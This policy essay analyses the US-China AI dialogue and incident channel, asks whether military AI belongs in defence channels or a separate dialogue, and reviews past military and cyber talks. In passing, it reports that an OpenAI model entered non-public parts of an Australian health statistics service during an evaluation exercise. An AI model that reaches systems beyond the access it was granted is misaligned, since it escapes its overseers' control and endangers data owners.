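Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel together as item seven, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The military memorandum on crisis communication appears below the eight items, in a separate paragraph that begins "In addition" and attributes the agreement to the two militaries.

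One summit therefore sent AI incidents and military incidents to different offices. The Pentagon and the PLA took up crisis communication in their own working group in November, while AI stayed with Bessent and He. No published text connects the two channels or explains how to handle a military incident that involves AI.

Each group of officials probably brought its own item to the summit, so the split may not have been deliberate. But it helped both governments. The PLA, which had twice refused to discuss AI, could agree to a memorandum that did not mention AI. The economic officials could agree on an AI channel without asking their armed forces for anything.

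Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, welcomed the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms. He told the Associated Press that it suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than the leaders' personal diplomacy (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). That fairly describes the military memorandum, which has a working group, but the AI channel has no publicly known working level.

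### Who would answer the phone?

Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Almost eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that this was still true. The public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert.

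Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. This suggests he was thinking of something like the June 2026 incident that EconoTimes mentions, in which an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's individual records.

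If such a model got into a Chinese military network instead, the Chinese would see an intrusion from an American company and would have no quick way of knowing it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a technical event could be misread as an attack because the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond. A prompt call from Washington could help a great deal.

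But the call would have to reach the right people. If it went to He Lifeng's staff, they could not order the PLA to hold back, because a vice premier has no authority over it. They would have to get the message to Xi or his staff, who would then pass it down to the officers watching the network. The Treasury would also have to relay a warning from Beijing, but this would be easier because it can call the Pentagon directly.

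It would be harder to choose a channel for an accident involving a weapon. If a software fault made a Chinese uncrewed boat hit an American destroyer, the US Navy would presumably try the military channels first, and a Chinese officer might be able to say that nobody had ordered the collision. The next question would be whether fifty other boats had the same fault. That is a question about AI, but the officials on the AI channel would know less about it than the officer on the military one.

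Having two channels also makes evasion easier. A Chinese officer who did not want to explain the boat could say that software faults belonged in the AI channel, and He's staff could say that boats were a matter for the military. The Pentagon could do the same if one of its boats were at fault. With no written threshold, neither side would be breaking an agreement.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests that cooperation could begin with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. This is a sensible way to start with commercial models, but it would probably leave weapons until last, because much of what each side would want to know about the other's weapons is secret.

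### Bessent's speech

On 10 November Bessent set out his expectations for the dialogue at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and wanted them to share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

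The first of these subjects is civilian, since companies release models and armies generally do not. The second could apply to weapons, but Bessent did not mention them. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese report on the speech, lists the warning channel and the testing of large models among his hopes for the talks but leaves out human judgment. EconoTimes points out that China's summary of the September agreement contains none of these detailed topics.

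Trump was not an obvious supporter of the agenda either. He had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times.

### What did the presidents agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump's opening remarks covered Iran, oil shipments, the trade balance and American farmers (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two men had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

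The table compares his words with what he and Xi had said before. Xi's words come from official Chinese accounts. The September remarks are from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), and the November remarks are from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Words | What they cover |
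|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Xi | AI "must be kept under human control" | All AI |
| 10 November | Bessent | "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" | AI in general |
| 19 November | Xi | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | All AI |
| 20 November | Bessent | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision that AI makes |
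| 20 November | Bessent, in the same interview | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The launch of major operations |

Only the narrower of Bessent's two versions would let an uncrewed boat fire on a helicopter autonomously, since that is hardly a major military operation. But one such shot could easily start a crisis. According to AsiaOne, Bessent also said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which suggests he meant the narrower version.

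"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", the word Xi used. An officer who approves two hundred computer-generated targets in ten minutes is involved in the decision, but few people would say he controls it. Xi, however, was talking about AI in general and did not mention the military. In September he had used "control" alongside calls for AI to be "people-centered" and to serve human progress, which is the language of civilian AI policy.

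Xinhua also reports the sentence about human control as Xi's statement of what the two countries should do. The same article says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so Xinhua was willing to report an agreement when there was one. Xi had said nearly the same thing about human control in September, so his words in Shenzhen do not suggest that he had accepted anything new.

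Bessent could still be right, since the two leaders may have agreed in private and Beijing may prefer not to publish a promise about the PLA. China's main account of the Lima meeting in 2024 also left out a sentence on military AI that a second Chinese account included. But after Lima, both governments quickly published the same words about nuclear weapons. More than two weeks after Shenzhen, the statement about human involvement still rests on Bessent's account.

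BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a short, unsigned summary, reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not describe them. It also reports that Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. If so, they may have discussed limits on a technology without settling which systems they meant.

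The Pentagon does not appear to have published its own account of the understanding or any instructions for carrying it out. American commanders take orders from the president and the Secretary of War and would not normally treat the Treasury Secretary's CNBC interview as an order, so the Pentagon's silence matters more to them than Beijing's.

### Did the November session take place?

Neither government appears to have announced a separate AI session in November, and no list of participants has been found. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not given a date for such a session. Bessent had said in his speech that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the Americans may have counted the leaders' conversation, or officials' talks around it, as the promised exchange.

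The economic officials announced their other work in November. Ng reports that China's commerce ministry said the new Board of Trade, which deals with tariff reductions, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. An unannounced AI meeting is possible, but a formal session that month would have been an achievement for both governments, and it would be odd to keep it secret.

Most likely, there was no separate session and the presidents' meeting took its place. If so, the summit produced a headline about military AI, but the people who might have worked out what it meant did not meet. By early December the incident channel still had no publicly named staff. The next opportunity is a summit in Miami in mid-December, where the presidents also have tariffs to settle.

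### What finance officials can and cannot do

The economic track is good at getting a proposal to the leaders. Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials over a weekend, and the White House included it in an announcement by Friday night. The sentence on nuclear weapons took diplomats about a year. This comparison overstates Bessent's achievement, because agreeing to set up a channel is much easier than agreeing on how to use it, but a junior diplomat probably could not have got even that far in a week.

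Bessent and He are also well matched. They lead on the same economic subjects for their countries, accept each other's rank, and can each get a decision from their president. They have avoided the arguments over protocol that have stopped defence ministers from meeting. But their economic roles give neither man knowledge of weapons or authority over them.

Treasury officials also have no way to check a military promise. Newsroom America reports that China has agreed to import at least 25 million metric tons of American soybeans over two years, and American officials can compare the shipments with that promise. No similar check exists for human involvement in military decisions, because a drone that needs its operator's approval to fire looks the same from the outside as one that doesn't, and Treasury officials have no access to the software of either.

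They cannot carry out the promise either. In Washington, the Pentagon would have to turn the presidents' words into rules, perhaps in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. In Beijing, the Central Military Commission would have to give the order. If an American admiral asked whether "involved" covers an operator who launched a drone an hour ago and has since lost contact with it, Bessent could tell him what the presidents said, but he could not settle the question for the Pentagon, let alone for the PLA.

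This is partly an ordinary division of labour, since leaders often agree on a principle and leave the details to specialists. A Treasury Secretary can convey a principle to a president as well as anyone else, but the specialists do not seem to have received the principle.

### Chips and military restraint

The economic track could be useful because it puts AI in the same talks as things China wants. Gregory Allen thought the PLA had refused to discuss AI partly because China had little to gain. A Pentagon official has little to offer that China wants, while talks that also cover chips and tariffs leave more room for a bargain. In theory, Washington could ease some chip controls in return for Chinese rules limiting autonomy in weapons.

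There is no public evidence that anyone has proposed this in 2026, and Bessent insists that the military understanding is separate from the competition over AI. He also could not deliver the chips alone, because the Commerce Department runs the export controls. He had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he said after Shenzhen that all of them were "committed to following President Trump's instructions" (AsiaOne).

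The chips on offer may not be worth much to Beijing either. Bessent said the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that there had been few Chinese orders for it. China would presumably want more in return for a promise about its weapons, but Washington is least willing to sell its best chips, partly because they could help the PLA.

Such a bargain would also be lopsided. Washington could count the chips it sold and China could use them immediately, but neither side's economic officials could tell whether the PLA had kept its part of the bargain. The United States could threaten to stop further sales if China cheated, but it would have to detect the cheating first.

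China could also withdraw from the AI talks to punish new export controls, much as it has suspended military talks over Taiwan. It did not do so in November, when the Commerce Department tightened its rules again on the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, including for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Xi still met Trump three days later and called for more coordination on the risks of AI.

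One good week does not settle the question, because both leaders had other reasons to want the summit. The trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, Bessent and He may have less reason to meet, and the AI dialogue has no other known venue.

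## Is AI better raised in military channels or in a separate dialogue?

The best venue depends on the subject. Military channels suit questions that officers must settle by giving orders to their own forces, such as how an uncrewed boat should behave near a foreign ship. A separate dialogue suits questions about commercial AI models, which civilians build and test. Most writers on this question prefer to start in one venue but don't rule out the other.

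Gregory Allen argues most firmly for military channels in his CSIS essay. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler reach a similar conclusion in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), urging the presidents to set principles and order revived military talks to work out the details. China-US Focus suggested in 2024 that AI could be added to existing talks on arms control and risk reduction.

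Two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing lean instead toward talks on less sensitive subjects. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, advises against "rushing into substantive military dialogues" and sees considerable room for talks on non-military subjects. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, would build trust through exchanges on topics such as AI safety principles and best practices.

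Other Chinese authors want military AI discussed directly. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026), an essay by a Peking University scholar, proposes treating it as a core issue in security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons. Zhou Bo, the retired PLA senior colonel, said at a lecture in Beijing that China and the United States should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe, according to Yang's *‘Machine warfare is coming’*. *Zhou Bo* (Pearls and Irritations, 2025) lists him as a former director in the Office for International Military Cooperation, which now meets the Pentagon's China desk. Despite his experience of the defence track, his call for rules does not specify which officials should negotiate them.

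Neither venue is likely to produce arms control. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the 2026 dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. They include no means of enforcement or verification. A venue should therefore be judged by whether it makes a dangerous misunderstanding less likely.

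### Power to commit the forces

Allen's argument starts from the chain of command: officers can order ships and aircraft to do things, while diplomats and finance officials cannot.

The officers who attend the talks may not be able to promise much either. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) says that people below the top leadership in China have little authority to make decisions, and that lower-level officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence. Nobody wants to answer the Americans until the leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. A senior colonel at a working group could hardly promise on his own that the PLA's boats will stop when they lose contact.

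But leaders can decide first and leave military officers to write the rules. In 2014, the US and China concluded two non-binding military memoranda, one on notifying each other of major activities and one on behaviour during encounters. Stokes and Remler want to take the same approach to AI. The PLA has never let its officers write such rules for AI, so we can only guess whether it would. Still, if diplomats or economic officials agreed on a limit for weapons, they would need the same officers to write the rules.

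### Operational and technical knowledge

Naval officers know how close ships normally pass and what a crew would regard as a threat. Without them, a civilian delegation could easily agree on a rule that no navy can follow.

Civilians know more about advanced AI models. CAISI tests them for the US government, but Asia Society says small teams inside the companies have the deepest knowledge. On the Chinese side, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 for managing the risks of such models.

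Official talks have so far made little use of these people. Asia Society found in July 2026 that American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety experts. A separate dialogue could include them, but a military delegation could include experts too. Experience with chatbots is also of limited use, since someone who tests whether a model will help build a bioweapon may know little about why a boat's sensors mistake a fishing net for open water.

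The best evidence on how much expertise the talks need comes from Track 2 dialogues. Xiao and Zhu report in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that American and Chinese experts had few real cases to study, so they worked through hypothetical ones, including autonomous systems in the deep ocean and large models that advise commanders. The experts agreed on the meaning of 25 terms but disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence.

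A rule for "intelligent" vessels might leave out a boat that follows a fixed route without an operator, because such a boat is autonomous but may not be intelligent in any useful sense. Officials in either venue could borrow the experts' definitions, so the need for definitions doesn't clearly favor either one.

### Survival in a political crisis

Critics of military channels have plenty of evidence that these channels fail when relations are bad. Freeman and McFarland recall that neither the US defence secretary nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could reach his Chinese counterpart during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin used the crisis line within hours after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, but Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declined to talk. The line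 worked in autumn 2020, when General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reassured his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not about to manufacture a crisis before the election.

Civilian channels have failed too. After the accidental American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take Bill Clinton's call. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador.

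The closest precedent for a separate technology dialogue is also discouraging. China suspended participation in a US–China cybersecurity working group after Washington indicted Chinese hackers with alleged PLA ties in 2014. The two military memoranda date from the same year, so military officials made progress while the technology talks stopped, the opposite of what a supporter of separate talks would predict.

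The present AI dialogue has survived some smaller disputes. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, notes that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "distillation" (training a model on another model's output). China still sent its delegation to New York 12 days later. But the dialogue has not yet faced a Taiwan crisis, and its supporters can only guess that He Lifeng would keep answering during one.

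The public record may also make every channel look less effective than it is. Lawfare points out that most crisis communications are classified, so the public may never hear about some that worked.

Freeman and McFarland recommend channels that nobody has much reason to suspend. They cite the low-profile talks that American and Chinese officials held from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, before their governments recognised each other. The meetings were reportedly little more than organised shouting, but they are credited with reducing the risk of war at several points. This is a point in favour of quiet diplomacy over both military hotlines and an AI dialogue that presidents announce at summits.

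### Secrecy and espionage

A PLA officer might suspect that Americans join talks to collect intelligence, and some Americans openly give this as a reason to talk. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue shows Americans where China is succeeding and failing, and helps them understand its vulnerabilities and even "how to exploit" them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

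Chu was talking about the new AI dialogue, so moving the subject out of military channels does not remove the suspicion. Asia Society describes a similar problem on the American side. When Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess its safety, people in Washington can easily hear this as pressure to hand over American technology.

Civilians at least have more public material to discuss. In September 2025 China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which grades risks and covers both misuse and loss of control. An American delegation could ask how the grades work without asking for secrets. The PLA has published nothing comparable about its weapons. Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, says China cannot be as open as the United States in crisis management because it is the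 weaker military power.

One answer is to ask the armed forces to disclose much less. Qi proposes a short template for AI incidents that would include the time, the sector affected, signs of spoofing and the steps taken to contain the problem. The two sides would use it to find out whether an anomaly is real and whether it is spreading, and would leave blame for later. Even this would reveal a little, since a navy that reports spoofing also reveals that it can detect it, but far less than test records would. Nobody knows whether the PLA would agree to this, and American law would still limit what the Pentagon could offer.

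### Breadth of the subject

An incident in spring 2026 supports the case for including civilians. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were in the air and personnel were preparing to board the ship before anyone discovered the error. One of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war".

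CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. If it was commercial, the people best able to explain the error worked for a company, and a call between two admirals would not have reached them. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in Track 2 talks, says no state has a monopoly on AI because it came mainly from the private sector. He was discussing proposals for a global AI agency, but two defence ministries would have the same difficulty.

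The technology was perhaps civilian, but the error became dangerous only when the military believed it. Huxiu writes that a senior analyst stopped the operation after rereading the report. If the remedy is to require a second source before boarding a ship, only the armed forces can order it.

Huxiu's commentator also suggests that the scare led to the AI incident channel, because CNN's report appeared two days before the talks in New York. The timing is weak evidence because officials had been planning the talks for months, and neither government has linked the scare to the channel.

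A broad agenda can make talks harder to prepare. Ryan Hass, another former official, told Edelman that the 2024 meeting in Geneva was "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Stokes and Remler think the two countries can make progress most easily on military AI, because both want to avoid an unintended war, while arguments about surveillance and commercial rivalry complicate other AI issues.

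Sun believes the less sensitive civilian subjects offer more room for progress. Hass and Edelman see the most interest in cyber threats to infrastructure and in terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. Past agreements don't strongly support any of these forecasts. The two countries have agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, and they have supported each other's UN resolutions on AI.

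### Trade, chips and Taiwan

Disputes over Taiwan have stopped military talks more than once. The AI dialogue, in its present form, is more exposed to disputes over trade. A supporter of the dialogue could call this an improvement, because negotiators can compromise on tariffs but not on Taiwan.

The governments have tried to keep chip export controls from disrupting their talks. Huxiu reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the controls were not on the agenda in New York. But the controls can still influence delegates without being on the agenda. Xiao writes that China sees them as an attempt to contain it, and that such mistrust has severely narrowed the space for talks on governing AI.

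A separate dialogue between diplomats would not keep out other disputes either. The Geneva meeting was separate from both the military and the trade talks, but China still used it to complain about chips. Military officers hear a broader complaint. According to Freeman and McFarland, Beijing regards crisis communications as a distraction from the "root cause" of instability, which it takes to be American disrespect for its political system and core interests. The American answer is that two boats may collide long before the governments resolve those disagreements.

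The fear that a trade dispute would end the AI dialogue is plausible, but so far it rests mostly on inference.

### Willingness to attend

The simplest argument for a separate dialogue is that China attends. Its officials came to Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2026, and they also go to multilateral meetings about military AI. Li Chijiang, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the delegation to the February 2026 summit in A Coruña and explained China's idea of "human-centered" military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

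Attendance is a weak measure of success, though, because the Chinese officials who come to these meetings do not control weapons. The arrangement also spares the PLA from answering questions. That may be partly why Beijing likes it, but this is conjecture.

The evidence that the PLA would refuse to discuss AI is old. Both refusals that Allen disclosed happened before mid-2022, and there is no public record of another request since. In March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapon systems must remain under human control (China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026)), so the ministry is willing to discuss the subject in public. But Jiang was responding to a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI, and it is easier for the ministry to criticise Washington than to answer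 US questions.

The purges are a further obstacle. *From Pandemic to Purges* finds that the PLA's senior-level meetings with foreigners dropped significantly in 2025 and attributes the drop to the purges. Even if the PLA were willing to talk, it might struggle to send someone senior.

Sun seems less opposed to discussing military subjects than his advice about "rushing" suggests. He was among the experts at a Hong Kong forum in November 2025 where speakers said that limits on military AI could make dialogue easier, according to Chen and Chen of the South China Morning Post. He seems to want agreement on principles first, with the armed forces joining later. The risk is that the armed forces never join, since the two presidents already agreed on a principle in 2024 and no known military talks followed from it.

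### A collision at night

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed American vessel and an uncrewed Chinese vessel collide in the South China Sea. The Chinese vessel turned just before the impact, and the Americans cannot tell whether an operator ordered the turn, the software initiated it, or someone fed the vessel a false position. The Chinese have the same doubts about why the American vessel did not slow down.

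| | Defence track | Diplomatic track | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | Operators and fleet staff within minutes, then the two theatre commands | The State Department from the Pentagon; the MFA from the PLA or from the Americans | The Treasury from the Pentagon; on the Chinese side, nobody has been publicly named |
| Who calls whom | One theatre commander calls the other, or the Pentagon uses the Defense Telephone Link | The American ambassador calls the MFA | The Treasury alerts He Lifeng's staff, if the collision counts as an AI incident |
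| Who can explain the software | Naval engineers and contractors, once they have the vessel's records | Nobody, unless the armed forces supply an answer | Nobody on the economic teams; company engineers, if a commercial model is at fault |
| Who can order a halt | Each commander, for vessels under his command | Nobody below the presidents on the Chinese side; the Pentagon on the American side, if diplomats persuade it | The same people as on the diplomatic track |

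The defence track is the fastest. The American commander can order his other uncrewed vessels to move ten miles away before anyone has explained what happened, and then call his Chinese counterpart, although the counterpart may not answer.

In 2016, a Chinese vessel seized an American uncrewed underwater vehicle. Freeman and McFarland write that the Chinese ship acknowledged American radio messages asking for the vehicle back and then ignored them. Nobody seems to have used the defence telephone line. A commander on either side can therefore stop his own boats and still fail to reassure the other side.

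A text line might help. Freeman and McFarland describe a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a system that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A Chinese duty officer could confirm receipt at half past two without committing anybody. Using something like Qi's template, the Americans could write that they had ordered no manoeuvre, that their vessel's position data might be false, and that their other vessels had pulled back. The PLA could check the last claim on its own radar but would have to take the first on trust.

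Meanwhile the American ambassador calls the foreign ministry, which may be hearing about the collision for the first time. The ministry asks the PLA what happened and waits. If the ministry takes 12 hours to respond, as it did in 2001, more vessels may have encountered each other by then. Diplomats would be more useful over the next few days, when the two governments need to agree on a public explanation and on who gets the wreckage.

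Officials on the AI incident channel would first have to decide whether the collision belongs there, because the two governments have published no threshold. A steering program may not be the kind of model the channel's designers had in mind, and nobody has been hurt. Huxiu reports that China does not want Washington to set the threshold alone.

The AI channel becomes more useful if engineers discover three days later that the fault is in a commercial vision model that also helps steer cargo ships. Transport officials and companies in both countries would then need a warning, and a line between the two navies would not reach them.

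The presidents could order a halt everywhere, but their staff might not wake them over a collision involving an uncrewed boat. If the presidents did speak that night, they would know less about the collision than the duty officers.

### Matching the subject to the venue

The choice is different for other subjects. The table separates tests of commercial models from tests of weapons because they involve different people and different secrets.

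| Subject | Best place to start | Who would have to join | Support in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Leaders, with diplomats preparing the text | Officers responsible for nuclear command, once the talks turn to procedures | Good for the principle; untested for the procedures |
| Testing of commercial models | Separate AI dialogue | CAISI, Chinese laboratories and companies | Some: both sides have public material, but there is no known official exchange of methods |
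| Testing of weapons | Track 2, then the defence track | Military test engineers | Little beyond the Track 2 exercises |
| Uncrewed systems at sea | Maritime safety talks | Naval engineers | Fairly good: the two navies already review rules for encounters there |

The leaders have already agreed on the principle for nuclear weapons, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus behind it. Applying the principle is harder. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He would break the systems and possible conflicts into individual steps and look for the risks in each. Stokes and Remler also want working-level experts to discuss how the principle would work in practice.

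The Diplomat's *Navigating AI Competition* suggests starting with what humans are allowed to do. An example is whether an officer who doubts a computer's warning may hold it back for five minutes or must pass it on at once. Diplomats cannot answer that, so Sun's plan seems to need the military talks he is reluctant to hurry. Officers might not answer either, because both governments remain opaque about AI in their nuclear systems, as *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) observes. Retired officers in Track 2 could at least work out which questions are worth asking.

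How much the two countries can share about testing depends on whether the system is commercial or military. Civilian specialists can compare how they check commercial models for dangerous abilities, and a finance minister can arrange for them to meet. For weapons, Qi suggests only that the two countries might one day share limited information about testing. They could begin by sharing methods but not results. For example, an American engineer might explain how many hours a boat must spend in rough seas before the Navy accepts it, without revealing how often the boat failed.

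Some proposals do not fit neatly into either military channels or a separate dialogue. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, has suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds in military AI, with scientists defining the thresholds, Yang reports. Scientists could do that in a separate dialogue, but the armed forces would have to observe the moratorium.

Rules for uncrewed vessels are the strongest case for a military venue. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, favour a standing AI dialogue but would still adapt existing defence channels for military AI "in the physical world". A rule might set a minimum distance from crewed ships, or require a vessel to show a particular light when no operator is in control. The lack of formal verification that Lonergan describes would matter less here, because each navy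 could see whether the other kept its distance.

The history of such rules is only somewhat encouraging. The Stimson Center notes that the United States and the Soviet Union made their agreements while relations were improving, and their forces were roughly balanced and met all over the world. American and Chinese forces mostly meet near China or areas it claims, so a rule that treats both navies equally would still favour the Americans. Freeman and McFarland say that Chinese leaders see such guardrails as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage the Americans to take more risks.

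Some in China are also concerned about accidents. Zhang (2025), in *Crisis Management*, warns that the likelihood of a crisis or conflict has risen markedly. A distance rule for uncrewed boats would also require the PLA to reveal very little, like the encounter rules it already reviews with the US Navy.

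## How could the defence and civilian talks be joined?

Discussing most subjects in military AI requires people from more than one venue, and there are at least six ways to connect the talks. Since 2011 the US and Chinese governments have tried versions of five, all on subjects other than AI.

Some writers would rather keep the defence and civilian talks separate. An article in The Diplomat (2024) argued that the two countries could share civilian standards for testing AI because military AI systems were still rare, and that leaving security out would make the talks more candid. This argument is less persuasive now that the American military has used AI extensively in the war with Iran, because talks that exclude military AI would leave out much of what worries China.

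### Officers in a civilian delegation

The simplest design would keep Bessent and He Lifeng in charge of the AI dialogue and have each bring an officer from his country's armed forces, ideally with an engineer. If the American officer asked what a Chinese uncrewed boat does after losing its radio link, the Chinese officer could pass the question up his own chain of command. He Lifeng's staff cannot do that. At the next session, the officer could give whatever answer the Central Military Commission had approved.

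The two countries held joint civilian-military talks in the 2010s. In January 2011 the PLA test-flew a new stealth fighter while Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, was in Beijing, and Gates said that China's civilian leaders had seemed surprised. He proposed a dialogue that would put diplomats and generals from both countries in one room. China's defence minister, General Liang Guanglie, later raised the idea with Gates himself, which an American official found encouraging, the U.S. Air Force reported. Some supporters of military contacts still want them partly to improve "military-civilian coordination", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*.

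The Strategic Security Dialogue first met in May 2011, as part of the annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue. The Chinese Embassy in the United States' *China-U.S. Strategic and Economic Dialogue 2011 Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2011) lists the participants. Deputy Secretary of State James Steinberg came with the Pentagon's policy chief, Michèle Flournoy; the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General James Cartwright; and the head of Pacific Command, Admiral Robert Willard. For China, the list names only Vice Foreign Minister Zhang Zhijun and General Ma Xiaotian, a deputy chief of the PLA's general staff.

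Because Ma was in the room, the Americans could put questions to the PLA without going through the foreign ministry. The American side included a diplomat, a policy official, a military adviser to the president and a commander in charge of ships, so it could have discussed almost any military subject. But the list doesn't include a technical specialist from either country. AI talks that used this design would include people with the power to make commitments, and each side would need to add technical experts.

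The published accounts of the dialogue in 2011 and 2016 mention no agreed rule or commitment, although the officials may have cleared up misunderstandings in private. USC's *U.S.-China Intersessional Strategic Security Dialogue* describes a session in May 2016. Antony Blinken, then deputy secretary of state, chaired it with Executive Vice Foreign Minister Zhang Yesui. The Pentagon's policy chief and Lieutenant General Ma Yiming of the Joint Staff Department also attended. The officials had "candid, constructive" discussions, including on maritime issues, and looked forward to a sixth round that June.

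The Strategic Security Dialogue ended in 2017 because the Trump administration replaced the whole annual meeting it was part of, not because China walked out. The dialogue had continued through earlier disputes. Officials held a round in July 2013 while the two governments were arguing about hacking (Glaser 2013, *Sizing Each Other Up at Sunnylands*), and they were still meeting two years after the United States indicted PLA officers.

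The dialogue shows that the PLA will send a general to talks led by diplomats, at least when relations are tolerable. It is uncertain whether it would send one to talks led by economic officials. If PLA officers attended, the American legal limits on military exchanges might also apply to the meeting, which they would not if only civilians took part.

### A military group under the AI dialogue

Bessent and He could instead set up a separate group on military AI. Each would choose a chair from his country's defence establishment, and the group would work through a short list of questions and report back. The officers and engineers could then spend two days on position data and radio links without having to attend the trade negotiations.

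The nearest precedent is the cyber working group of 2013, which also met as part of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. The two governments set it up that April under Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, and Dai Bing of the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*. The Washington Free Beacon's *U.S., China Talk Cyber Theft at Strategic Dialogue* (2013) reported that Eric Rosenbach, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, led the American side with Painter. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013) says both countries sent high-ranking civilian and military officials to the first meeting, in Washington on 8 July.

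China wanted commercial theft kept separate from military hacking and espionage, and the Americans agreed. An American official said both sides had made practical proposals. But the group had less than a year to act on them, and it isn't known to have reached any agreement.

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five officers of the PLA's Unit 61398 for hacking American companies. The charges were the department's first against hackers working for a state, according to CFR's *Indictment of PLA officers* (2014). China suspended its cyber working group with the US the same day. Qin Gang, the foreign ministry's spokesman, blamed an American "lack of sincerity" and called the charges fabricated, according to China Daily's *China suspends cyber working group activities with US* (2014).

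American officials tried to revive the group when Secretary of State John Kerry visited Beijing that July, but they "came home empty-handed", according to FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip* (2014). Talks resumed in a new group in May 2016, after a two-year break, once Barack Obama and Xi had reached a pact on hacking. The Fiscal Times (2016) reported that officials from the foreign, defence and other ministries took part and planned to meet again within six months.

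Painter and Rosenbach had no control over the Justice Department's prosecutors, who had their own reasons to act. American companies had lost trade secrets, and the government wanted to establish that states should not steal them. Officials running a dialogue cannot easily protect it against this kind of event, because a government rarely cancels a prosecution to save a meeting.

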